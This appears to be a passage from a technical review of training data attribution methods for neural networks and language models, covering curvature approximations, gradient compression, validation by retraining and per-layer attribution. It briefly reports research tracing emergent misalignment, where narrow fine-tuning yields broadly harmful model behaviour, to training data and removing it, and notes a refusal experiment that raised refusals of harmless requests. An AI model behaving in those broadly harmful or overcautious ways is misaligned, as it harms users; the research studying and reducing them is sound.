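The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. $A$ and $S$ each have 4,096 rows and columns, so the computer stores two matrices of about 16.8 million entries each instead of one block of $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so the computer never has to construct the full block. Inverting the two factors takes on the order of $10^{11}$ operations, compared with nearly $5 \times 10^{21}$ for the block. The computer inverts the factors only once, however many outputs one later wants to explain.

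The approximation would be exact if $a$ and $g$ were independent, but in a trained network they usually aren't. If an input and an output gradient are both 2 on half the examples and 0 on the rest, the true curvature, which is the average of $a^2g^2$, is 8. The approximation instead multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$, which are both 2, and gives 4. Without damping, that direction would get twice the weight it should in the score.

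EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, repairs part of this error. K-FAC computes the curvature along each of its 16.8 million directions by multiplying one of 4,096 eigenvalues of $A$ by one of 4,096 eigenvalues of $S$. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one separately, as the average squared gradient in that direction. Because it keeps the directions, it can't fix any that are wrong. The measurement requires another pass over data. Damping is easy to apply, because one adds $\lambda$ to each measured value before dividing.

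Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The scores were about as close to the penalised target described above as those from stochastic estimation, and took far less time to compute. They covered only the parameters in the multilayer perceptron layers, not those in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

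### Whether closer curvature gives better scores

A more accurate Hessian can improve influence scores even though neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of digits measuring 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the data and compared the results with the scores' predictions. The exact Hessian and Gauss-Newton did best, followed by Gauss-Newton without the connections between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

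They also measured how much each simplification contributed to the error in the curvature and to the loss of score quality. These results are for a network with eight layers:

| Simplification | Share of curvature error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score quality, 10 epochs | Share of curvature error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score quality, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
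| Dropping curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% (slight gain) | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues emphasise that the Kronecker step causes most of the curvature error, but the other columns matter more to someone who wants good scores. K-FAC and EK-FAC both omit the curvature between layers. After 1,000 epochs (passes over the training set), this omission caused only 8 per cent of the curvature error but almost half of the damage to the scores.

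It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Hong and colleagues didn't test transformers, the architecture of current language models, and the differences between the methods' results shrank as training neared convergence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) worked with GPT-2-style language models and dropped the eigenvalue correction because they hadn't found that it clearly improved attribution. But they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, so their experience doesn't directly contradict the digit experiments.

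### Compressing the gradients

K-FAC makes the curvature manageable but leaves every training gradient at full length. Projection shortens the gradients before storage by multiplying each one by the same matrix $P$, which has few rows.

The dot product of two gradients $u$ and $v$ roughly survives this treatment even when $P$ is random. Take a row $r$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ by coin flip. Then

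$$(r \cdot u)(r \cdot v) = u \cdot v + \sum_{i \neq j} r_i r_j \, u_i v_j$$

In the first term, each sign is multiplied by itself, which gives 1. The remaining terms have random signs and average to zero. When $k$ rows are averaged, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 1.6 per cent for $k = 4{,}096$. Projection is therefore more reliable for finding the top of a ranking than for ordering the middle. A training example whose gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the test gradient will stand out after compression, but two examples at 0.005 and 0.01 may well be ranked in the wrong order.

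Plain projection has an awkward cost of its own. For a model with eight billion parameters and 4,096 rows, Choe and colleagues calculate that $P$ would take up 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra, projects $a$ and $g$ separately and multiplies the short results:

$$(P_a \otimes P_g)(a \otimes g) = P_a a \otimes P_g g$$

In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, shortening both lists to 64 numbers gives a compressed gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries without computing the full gradient. The projection matrices for the whole model then take about one gigabyte.

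The coin-flip argument covers plain dot products but is less informative about scores with an inverse Hessian between the two gradients. Choe and colleagues instead justify projection by comparing it with damping. They assume that gradients tend to be smaller in flat directions, so that every direction contributes about equally to a score before damping. Damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with curvature 10 keeps 99 per cent of its contribution and one with curvature 0.01 keeps 9 per cent. Projection onto the steep directions would remove the flat directions' contributions entirely.

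This suggests building $P_a$ and $P_g$ from the leading eigenvectors of the K-FAC factors, which are estimated from the data. This choice beat random projection on two image benchmarks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues used random matrices for their larger language models.

TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compresses gradients by random projection and estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. It also rescales gradients using statistics from the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model during training. Its developers trained models of up to eight billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and could score every passage for every query.

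For the same layer as before, the methods need the following numbers:

| Method | Curvature entries | Gradient entries per training example | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0 | 16.8 million | All curvature |
| K-FAC | 33.6 million | 16.8 million | Curvature between layers; the link between $a$ and $g$ |
| EK-FAC | 50.3 million | 16.8 million | Curvature between layers; directions that K-FAC gets wrong |
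| LoGra, 64 by 64 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | Curvature between layers; everything outside the projection |

Compression reduces accuracy somewhat. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC in Choe and colleagues' retraining tests on small models. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, retrained it 400 times on altered data and compared the outcomes with the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. Neither correlation is high, which is a reason for caution about these methods even though they now take little compute.

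### Decisions that change the ranking

The same method can produce different lists of influential training examples for the same model, because it leaves several choices open, such as whether to normalise the gradients. Choe and colleagues found that unnormalised scores often put outliers with very large gradients at the top, whatever the query. They divided each score by the square root of the example's self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. TrackStar scales every gradient to length 1, as do Sindlinger and colleagues, so the score becomes a cosine similarity.

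Suppose the test gradient has length 1. Without normalisation, a training example whose gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with the test gradient scores 3, and one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. After normalisation, the scores are just the cosines, so the second example ranks first. The second example probably looks more relevant to a reader, but the first would have changed the output more.

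Normalised scores no longer estimate how removing an example would change the loss, and summing them over a group doesn't predict the effect of removing the group. Scaling every gradient to length 1 also cancels the training-loss term, so examples with almost no influence can rank high, the same problem Koh and Liang found when they deleted that term.

Researchers must also choose which documents to score. Grosse and colleagues narrowed the candidates with TF-IDF, a search technique that favours documents sharing rare words with the query. As Choe and colleagues point out, this may exclude influential texts that express the same idea in other words. A random sample avoids that bias but will usually miss any particular document. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled five million sentences and, for questions about facts, added every sentence that contained the fact. They could do this because they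 knew which sentences to look for, but someone investigating an unexplained output doesn't.

Attributing the loss on a whole answer can also mislead, because that loss depends on grammar, length and tone, and the top documents may have influenced those rather than the claim that puzzled the reader. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also scored pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" and subtracted one score from the other. Without normalisation, the difference is exactly the influence on the gap between the two losses. Normalisation makes this only approximate, because it rescales the two test gradients by different amounts.

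Some behaviours have no single correct answer on which to compute a loss. For these, Bergson, a software library built by Quirke and colleagues, uses a reward instead. The user generates several responses, another language model rates how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and Bergson weights each response's gradient by its rating. Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data leads to broadly harmful behaviour, to training data. Quirke and colleagues report that removing the data identified this way reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

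### Software and computing costs

Once the curvature takes little compute to approximate, most of the remaining computation goes to the training gradients, so it helps to compute each one as few times as possible. Grosse and colleagues processed dozens of queries together in one pass over the candidate texts. Bergson can do this too, or it can store compressed gradients on disk and compare them with new queries. Storing the gradients is worthwhile when there are many queries, while recomputing them on each pass needs little disk space and no compression.

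Choe and colleagues compared the speed of EK-FAC and LoGra on Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC would have needed 11,300 hours on an A100 graphics processor to score 256 queries, because it had to recompute the training gradients for every small batch of queries. That would cost about $45,000 at the $4 an hour they quote. LoGra processed pairs of training and test texts about 6,500 times as fast, so scoring would take under two hours. Part of this speedup came from batching, because LoGra handled 256 queries at once and EK-FAC only four. With four queries each, LoGra was about 130 times as fast. LoGra also needed 3.5 terabytes of disk space and a preparatory pass of roughly 60 hours at the reported speed.

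The number of operations needed to compute an exact dot product depends on the method. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that either builds the full gradients or works directly with the lists $a$ and $g$, whichever takes fewer operations. Both methods give the same scores. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer and texts of 512 tokens, according to the paper's formulas, using the lists takes about 8 times fewer operations when comparing one pair of texts. When comparing 256 texts against 256 others, building the full gradients takes about 25 times fewer operations.

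In its developers' benchmark, dattri-LLM ran on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. It computed gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC for a model with 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. Quirke and colleagues report that Bergson handled 72 billion parameters for gradient dot products and 14 billion for EK-FAC on eight A100s. The comparison isn't quite even, because dattri-LLM compressed the gradients while Bergson used full-size curvature factors. The speed test scored only 512 training sequences, or about 260,000 tokens, and C4 has some 600,000 times as many tokens. The test shows that a model of this size fits in memory, but scoring its pretraining data would still take an enormous amount of computation.

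One can also avoid per-example training gradients by swapping the roles of the training text and the output. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the influence formula gives the same number when $z$ and $z_{\text{test}}$ are exchanged. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model towards the output and another away from it, for ten steps each, and measure the difference between the copies' losses on each training text. This requires only forward passes over the training set, but they must be repeated for every new output. The texts are ranked by the absolute difference, so the ranking doesn't show whether a text supported the output or worked against it. In a retraining check with four outputs from a small model, removing the texts this method ranked highest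 raised the loss more than removing TrackStar's.

For people outside the companies that train large models, missing checkpoints are often a bigger obstacle than computing time. Quirke and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so users can apply methods that need earlier checkpoints only to fine-tuning they do themselves. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, produces gradients with far fewer entries, but the influence scores then cover only the fine-tuning data. Bergson also can't yet track the experts in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many expert subnetworks.

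## Checking influence scores against retraining

Every method described so far returns a ranking of training examples, even when the approximations behind it have failed. A convincing ranking is weak evidence that the method worked, because people are good at finding connections between a document and an output. Better evidence comes from tests that the scores could fail, most of which involve retraining the network on altered data.

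### Four tests

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test, because it measures the change that an influence score predicts. Repeating it for many examples lets researchers calculate the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. But removing one example among millions usually changes an output so little that random differences between training runs can hide the effect.

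Removing a group of high-scoring examples has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. The test needs a control run with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because removing any data changes a network somewhat.

The linear datamodelling score applies the same idea to random subsets:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of it.
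2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the test input.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the recorded losses, and average it over several test inputs.

The word "linear" refers to step 3, which treats the effect of a group as the sum of its members' effects. The earlier example with the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 is small enough to do by hand. For the test value 3, the four influence scores are −3, −2, −1 and 6, where positive means harmful. There are six ways to choose half of the data:

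| Training half | Sum of scores | Actual loss on test value 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −5 | 1.125 |
| 1 and 3 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −3 | 0.125 |
| 1 and 10 | 3 | 3.125 |
| 2 and 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 and 10 | 5 | 6.125 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.77. For the test value 1 it is exactly 1, so the linear datamodelling score, which is the average of the two, is about 0.89. A score this high can coexist with serious errors about individual examples. Here the predicted order of the three halves without the 10 is backwards, and the formula was badly wrong about removing only the 10, as shown in the earlier table.

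A recovery test checks whether examples with a known property rank high. For example, a researcher might swap the labels of 100 training scans and count how many of them appear among the highest scores. The simplest versions need no retraining, but they are less informative. A method may find mislabelled scans merely because their gradients are large, without being able to predict the effect of removing them.

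### Early evidence of fragile scores

Koh and Liang's validation on a tiny convolutional network had been encouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) examined whether it would hold for other networks and reached a pessimistic conclusion. They began with Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because a network for it is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They took the test flower with the highest loss and compared predicted with actual effects for the top sixth of the training examples.

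The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. Replacing the exact Hessian with stochastic estimation changed the results only slightly on this dataset, so the estimation wasn't the main source of error. Basu and colleagues suspected the straight-line approximation, because the loss curved more sharply in deeper networks. The accuracy also varied with the test input, so good results on a few inputs don't guarantee good results on others. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy results.

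Given that last finding, the problem may lie partly in the tests. For this reason, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the metrics and procedures used for validation in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested stability instead of accuracy. They trained networks on the same data but varied the random starting values, the order of the data or the batch size, then compared the resulting scores for 200 test examples. All the methods were extremely sensitive to the starting values. According to a summary in *Make Every Example Count* (2023), the Spearman correlation for influence functions stayed below 0.07. The top 10 per cent of two rankings shared at most 33 per cent of their examples, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance.

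Leave-one-out retraining was among the most unstable methods in this comparison. If its results differ between two networks, the networks may depend on different examples, and an accurate influence function should then give different scores for each. The most stable methods also did worst in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's practical tests, so stability isn't a sign of quality.

Some scores, such as self-influence, change much less with retraining. Self-influence is an example's influence on its own loss, and people use it to find mislabelled or unusual data. In *Make Every Example Count*, TracIn's self-influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between two fine-tuning runs of a question-answering model, even though the runs differed in starting values, data order and batch size. For a translation model, the correlation was 0.87. So a list of unusual training examples may stay much the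 same after retraining even when a list of the examples that influenced a particular output does not.

### The proximal Bregman response

A low correlation with retraining could mean that the computation is inaccurate, or that it accurately estimates something else. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated these possibilities by splitting the gap into five parts:

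- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining normally begins from random starting values, while the influence formula describes a small move away from the finished network. For a bowl-shaped loss both lead to the same place. A neural network's loss has many low points, and they may lead to different ones.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping by $\lambda$ amounts to penalising the squared distance from the current parameters, which retraining does not do.
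- **Non-convergence gap.** Training usually stops early. Training again for longer then changes the network for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** Conjugate gradients and stochastic estimation solve for the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

Across tasks from regression to language modelling, the first three accounted for most of the discrepancy. The linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most neural networks. This conflicts with the explanation Basu and colleagues favoured, which was linearisation error.

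Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that includes the first three differences, so that they no longer count as errors. They called it the proximal Bregman response function. In plain words, it takes the finished network and makes it do worse on one training example, while keeping both its outputs on the training data and its parameters close to what they were. As a formula:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \epsilon L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

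Here $\hat\theta$ are the trained network's parameters and $\epsilon$ is the weight taken away from $z$, so $\epsilon = 1/n$ means removing $z$. $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence between the old and new outputs on example $i$, which is the height of the loss at the new output above the tangent line at the old one. For half the squared error, this is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The divergence doesn't depend on the label. If the network outputs 0.8 where the label is 1, ordinary training would push the output towards 1, but the divergence is smallest at 0.8, so the effect of unfinished training disappears.

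In the four-number example with damping of $\lambda = 1$, the influence formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the mean by −0.75. This is fairly close to the proximal Bregman response of −0.86 but far from the shift of −2 that retraining gives. With no damping, the proximal Bregman response equals the result of retraining in this example.

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues adopted this view for their language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents the proximal Bregman response as a way to avoid the poor performance of the original formulation.

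The argument is sound, but its usefulness depends on the question. Knowing which examples the finished network is most sensitive to may be enough to find a mislabelled scan. But a patient who asks whether the network would have predicted "tumour" without a certain hospital's scans is asking about retraining, and agreement with the proximal response doesn't answer that. The response also depends on the damping $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses. Changing $\lambda$ changes the question slightly, and readers can't detect that change from the ranking alone.

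### Differentiating through the training run

Another reply is to abandon the picture of a lowest point and follow what training did. Training is a long chain of updates, and each update depends on the parameters from the one before. One can differentiate the end of the chain with respect to the weight of an example at the step where training used it. This is called unrolled differentiation. Suppose training used $z$ alone at step $t^*$, with plain gradient steps and $T$ steps in total. Skipping that update would change the test loss by about

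$$\eta_{t^*} \, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^{\top} \Big[ \prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_{t^*})$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$. The product in brackets tracks what later steps did to the original push. In a direction with curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the push by $1 - \eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, only 0.5 per cent of it is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95 per cent is left. TracIn leaves the product out and so treats the whole push as permanent.

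The same reasoning shows where the inverse Hessian comes from. If an example contributes to every step, its contributions add up to $\eta\,[1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots]$, which approaches $1/h$ as the number of steps grows. Real training may stop well before the sum gets close to this limit. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of $h = 0.001$, the sum reaches only 95 after 1,000 steps, against a limit of 1,000, so the influence formula would overstate the example's effect in this flat direction about tenfold. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) makes the same point and adds that unrolling can account for the learning rate schedule and for an example's position in the run.

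Following every training step exactly takes a lot of computation and storage, so the 2024 paper introduces SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) states the method's assumption that, within each segment, the gradients and the Gauss-Newton curvature are independent of each other and their statistics stay constant. This allows one average matrix to replace thousands of different ones. The assumption is least plausible when the network changes quickly, as it tends to do early in training.

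MAGIC avoids these simplifications and computes the derivative almost exactly. When Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC achieved linear datamodelling scores near 1.0, while the methods they compared it with stayed below 0.4. MAGIC also predicted the new loss almost exactly. Its accuracy dropped when they removed 20 per cent, because the effects of many removals no longer add up linearly.

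This result helps explain the earlier failures by showing that, for small removals, a straight-line prediction can be nearly perfect in a deep network if it uses the right derivative. But that derivative describes only one run, and computing it requires a full record of the run, which outsiders almost never have. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their experiments because the methods are hard to apply to many queries.

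Methods that follow the training run can also follow the wrong kind of run. Most of their formulas assume plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both with retraining runs that left an example out of a single step and kept everything else the same. These are the Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for three networks:

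| Network and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain steps | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

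Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the digit network. Larger steps make each straight-line approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over the rest of the run. Scores are therefore less reliable for examples that training used early than for those it used late. Deng and colleagues also estimated the error for each example without retraining, and their estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters. These figures aren't comparable with MAGIC's, because predicting the small effect of one example at one step is a different task from predicting the effect of removing 1 per cent of the data.

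### One training run or many

Unrolling explains a single training run, with its particular starting values and order of examples. Another run on the same data would have produced a different network. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) account for this randomness by studying how the distribution of outputs over possible training runs depends on the dataset.

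Suppose randomness in training gives the "tumour" score for one scan a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing a certain training scan lowers the average score by 0.01. Comparing one run with the training scan against one without it is then almost useless for detecting the effect. To make the difference twice as large as its standard error, one needs about 200 runs of each kind, or 400 runs to test one training scan. A tester who retrained only once per example would find that even perfect influence scores hardly correlate with the measured changes.

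Leave-one-out tests that compare only averages can also miss effects. For example, the scores might be close to 0.5 in every run that includes the training scan, while half of the runs without it give 0.2 and half give 0.8. The mean is the same, but including the scan makes the network far more predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples that drastically changed the distribution of a measurement without necessarily changing its mean.

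They also derived influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation without assuming that the loss is convex. This justifies the formula for neural networks better than its original derivation did, but it doesn't make the scores accurate for a training run of ordinary length, as the flat direction above shows.

Whether to explain one training run or many depends on the purpose. The patient's scan went through one network, so an explanation of the output should concern that network. For someone deciding whether to keep a dataset for future training, the average and spread over many runs are more useful.

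### Training with and without a known property

Tests based on retraining check the numerical scores, but users mostly read the top-ranked examples. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether those examples contain what the model needed for its answer. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and used an automatic filter to remove every training sentence that showed it. Then they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the removed sentences evidently made the difference there. For these questions, an influence method should rank the removed sentences near the top.

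Each grammatical question was a pair of sentences, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the model had to rank the correct answer above 4 to 59 alternatives in three wordings. The results below come from models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Precision is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, and is reported for the best of three methods: plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

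| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Best precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negation ("not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
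| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

On average, the methods did find relevant sentences. Even 35 per cent is far better than chance for facts, because the supporting sentences are a tiny share of five million candidates. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

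However, a much simpler method, BM25, did surprisingly well. It is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and does not use the model. It recovered the reflexives with 100 per cent precision, against 30, and equalled the best influence method on word order in questions. It did worse on the other properties. With facts, this was partly because comparing a right answer with a wrong one ("Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany") left only the country to search for. BM25 improved a lot when it could use the correct sentence alone.

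For reflexives and negation, the influence methods also had to compare the correct sentence with the incorrect one to find the right examples, but in practice the correct output is often unknown.

Many of the sentences that lacked the property were related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can help because it also links "boy" to a masculine word. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. About 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation, which gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short text.

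A model may really have learned about Paris from thousands of sentences that mention only Paris, so the remaining 14 or 70 per cent can't be read as an error rate. The small drop in accuracy after filtering supports this. The Wikipedia models differed in the required direction on only 261 facts, so most facts that the full model knew didn't depend on the removed sentences. The filter also removed sentences that mention only one of the two names if that name had fewer than 30,000 mentions in the corpus, but kept those that mention only a more common name, such as France. Because it removed one-name and two-name sentences together, the drop in accuracy doesn't show how much each kind contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained with a single random seed per model, used only GPT-2-style models, and could not be sure that their filters caught everything. The filtered model's 91.3 per cent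 on "there" sentences suggests that some slipped through, though the construction may just be easy to learn.

### Agreement between methods, and what deletion does

Retraining a large model is too expensive for most people, who may instead run two methods and trust the results if they agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed on which documents were similar, but only moderately on how to rank them. Agreement was low between methods that used different kinds of information.

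Gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian produced rankings with almost no correlation, yet one method's scores could predict well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this as a sign that methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the full ranking. But their prediction model learned a separate weight for each test input and could make it negative, so two methods that ranked documents in opposite orders would also predict each other well. They also compared scores on 1,000 random documents, most of which probably have little influence on any given output, while users care about the few that rank highest.

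Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their scores are accurate, because methods that share an approximation can share its errors. If two methods list different training examples as influential for the same model, the lists depend on the method as well as the model.

A more practical check is to change the high-scoring examples and see whether the model behaves differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. The researchers used EK-FAC to find the 2.5 per cent of fine-tuning examples that supposedly encouraged abstention most and the 2.5 per cent that supposedly discouraged it most. They then fine-tuned four models again in the same data order, with these examples deleted or counted twice, and did the same with random examples as a control.

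Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deleting or reweighting training examples, but deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes the behaviour moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to decline them, abstention rose much more than when they rewrote random examples. Rewriting the answers in the other direction lowered abstention.

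An experiment on refusing harmful requests had a similar outcome. On one benchmark, the unmodified model scored 0.792. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 0.784, and deleting random ones lowered it to 0.763. Rewriting random examples as refusals gave 0.795, while rewriting the influential ones gave 0.880 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Rewriting the answers to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.334 with the influential examples and 0.346 with random ones, so the choice of examples hardly mattered on this benchmark.

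Luo and colleagues note that rewriting an example's answer doesn't test the influence formula, because the new answer changes the example's gradient. Their results suggest that the scores found examples relevant to the behaviour, even though removing them made little difference, probably because other examples can teach the same behaviour. Deletion does sometimes work. Researchers reduced emergent misalignment by removing data they had traced with influence scores, and the harmful behaviour in that case may have come from a narrower set of examples.

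### Warning signs and how to check them

The table starts with checks that need no retraining.

| Warning sign | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The same documents top the list for every output | Score several unrelated outputs and compare the lists |
| The top documents merely share words with the output | Run BM25 on the same candidates |
| Very short fragments rank high | Compare the rankings with and without normalisation |
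| The ranking depends on an arbitrary setting | Recompute the scores with several values of damping |
| The formula assumes a different kind of training | Compare its optimiser and learning rates with the training log |
| A high correlation comes from two separate clusters | Plot the points and compute the correlation within each cluster |
| The scores hold for only one training run | Train with other seeds and data orders, and compare the top tenths of the rankings |
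| The measured effect is no larger than random variation | Repeat the unaltered training several times before removing anything |
| The validation kept the network close to its trained state | Retrain from new random starting values |
| The top examples matter no more than any others | Remove equally many random examples as a control |
| The model can do the same without the supposed source | Train without every example that has the property, and test again |

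## Tracing influence to layers, components and concepts

An influence score for the whole network is a sum of contributions from individual parameters. Grouping those contributions by layer gives some indication of where in the network a training example would have its effect. One can also replace the output in the formula with an internal quantity, such as the activity of one component, and rank training examples by their effect on it.

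### Splitting a score by layer

K-FAC and EK-FAC ignore curvature between layers, so they multiply each layer's gradients by that layer's own inverse curvature. As Grosse and colleagues point out, this makes the total a plain sum over layers:

$$\text{score}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \nabla_\ell L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} (G_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla_\ell L(z)$$

Here $\nabla_\ell$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$, $G_\ell$ is that layer's curvature, and positive scores indicate helpful examples. Suppose a network has three layers with one weight each:

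| Layer | Test gradient | Training gradient | Curvature plus damping | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1.0 |
| Total | | | | 2.5 |

Layer 2 accounts for 120 per cent of the total because layer 3's contribution has the opposite sign. This supports only the claim that, if the example had counted slightly more in training, the shift in layer 2's weight would have done the most to lower the test loss. It doesn't show that layer 2 stores what the model learned from the example, because layer 2's gradient depends on layer 1's output and on what layer 3 does with layer 2's output. Layer 2's contribution is also large partly because its curvature is small. With layer 1's curvature of 4, the contribution would be 0.75.

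The split between layers is less certain than the total influence. If layers 2 and 3 also have a curvature of 0.5 between them, which K-FAC would ignore, the full formula still gives 2.5, but layer 2 now contributes 4 and layer 3 contributes −2. A retraining test could confirm the total even if the split is wrong. Hong and colleagues found in their digit experiments that this curvature can matter a lot in real networks.

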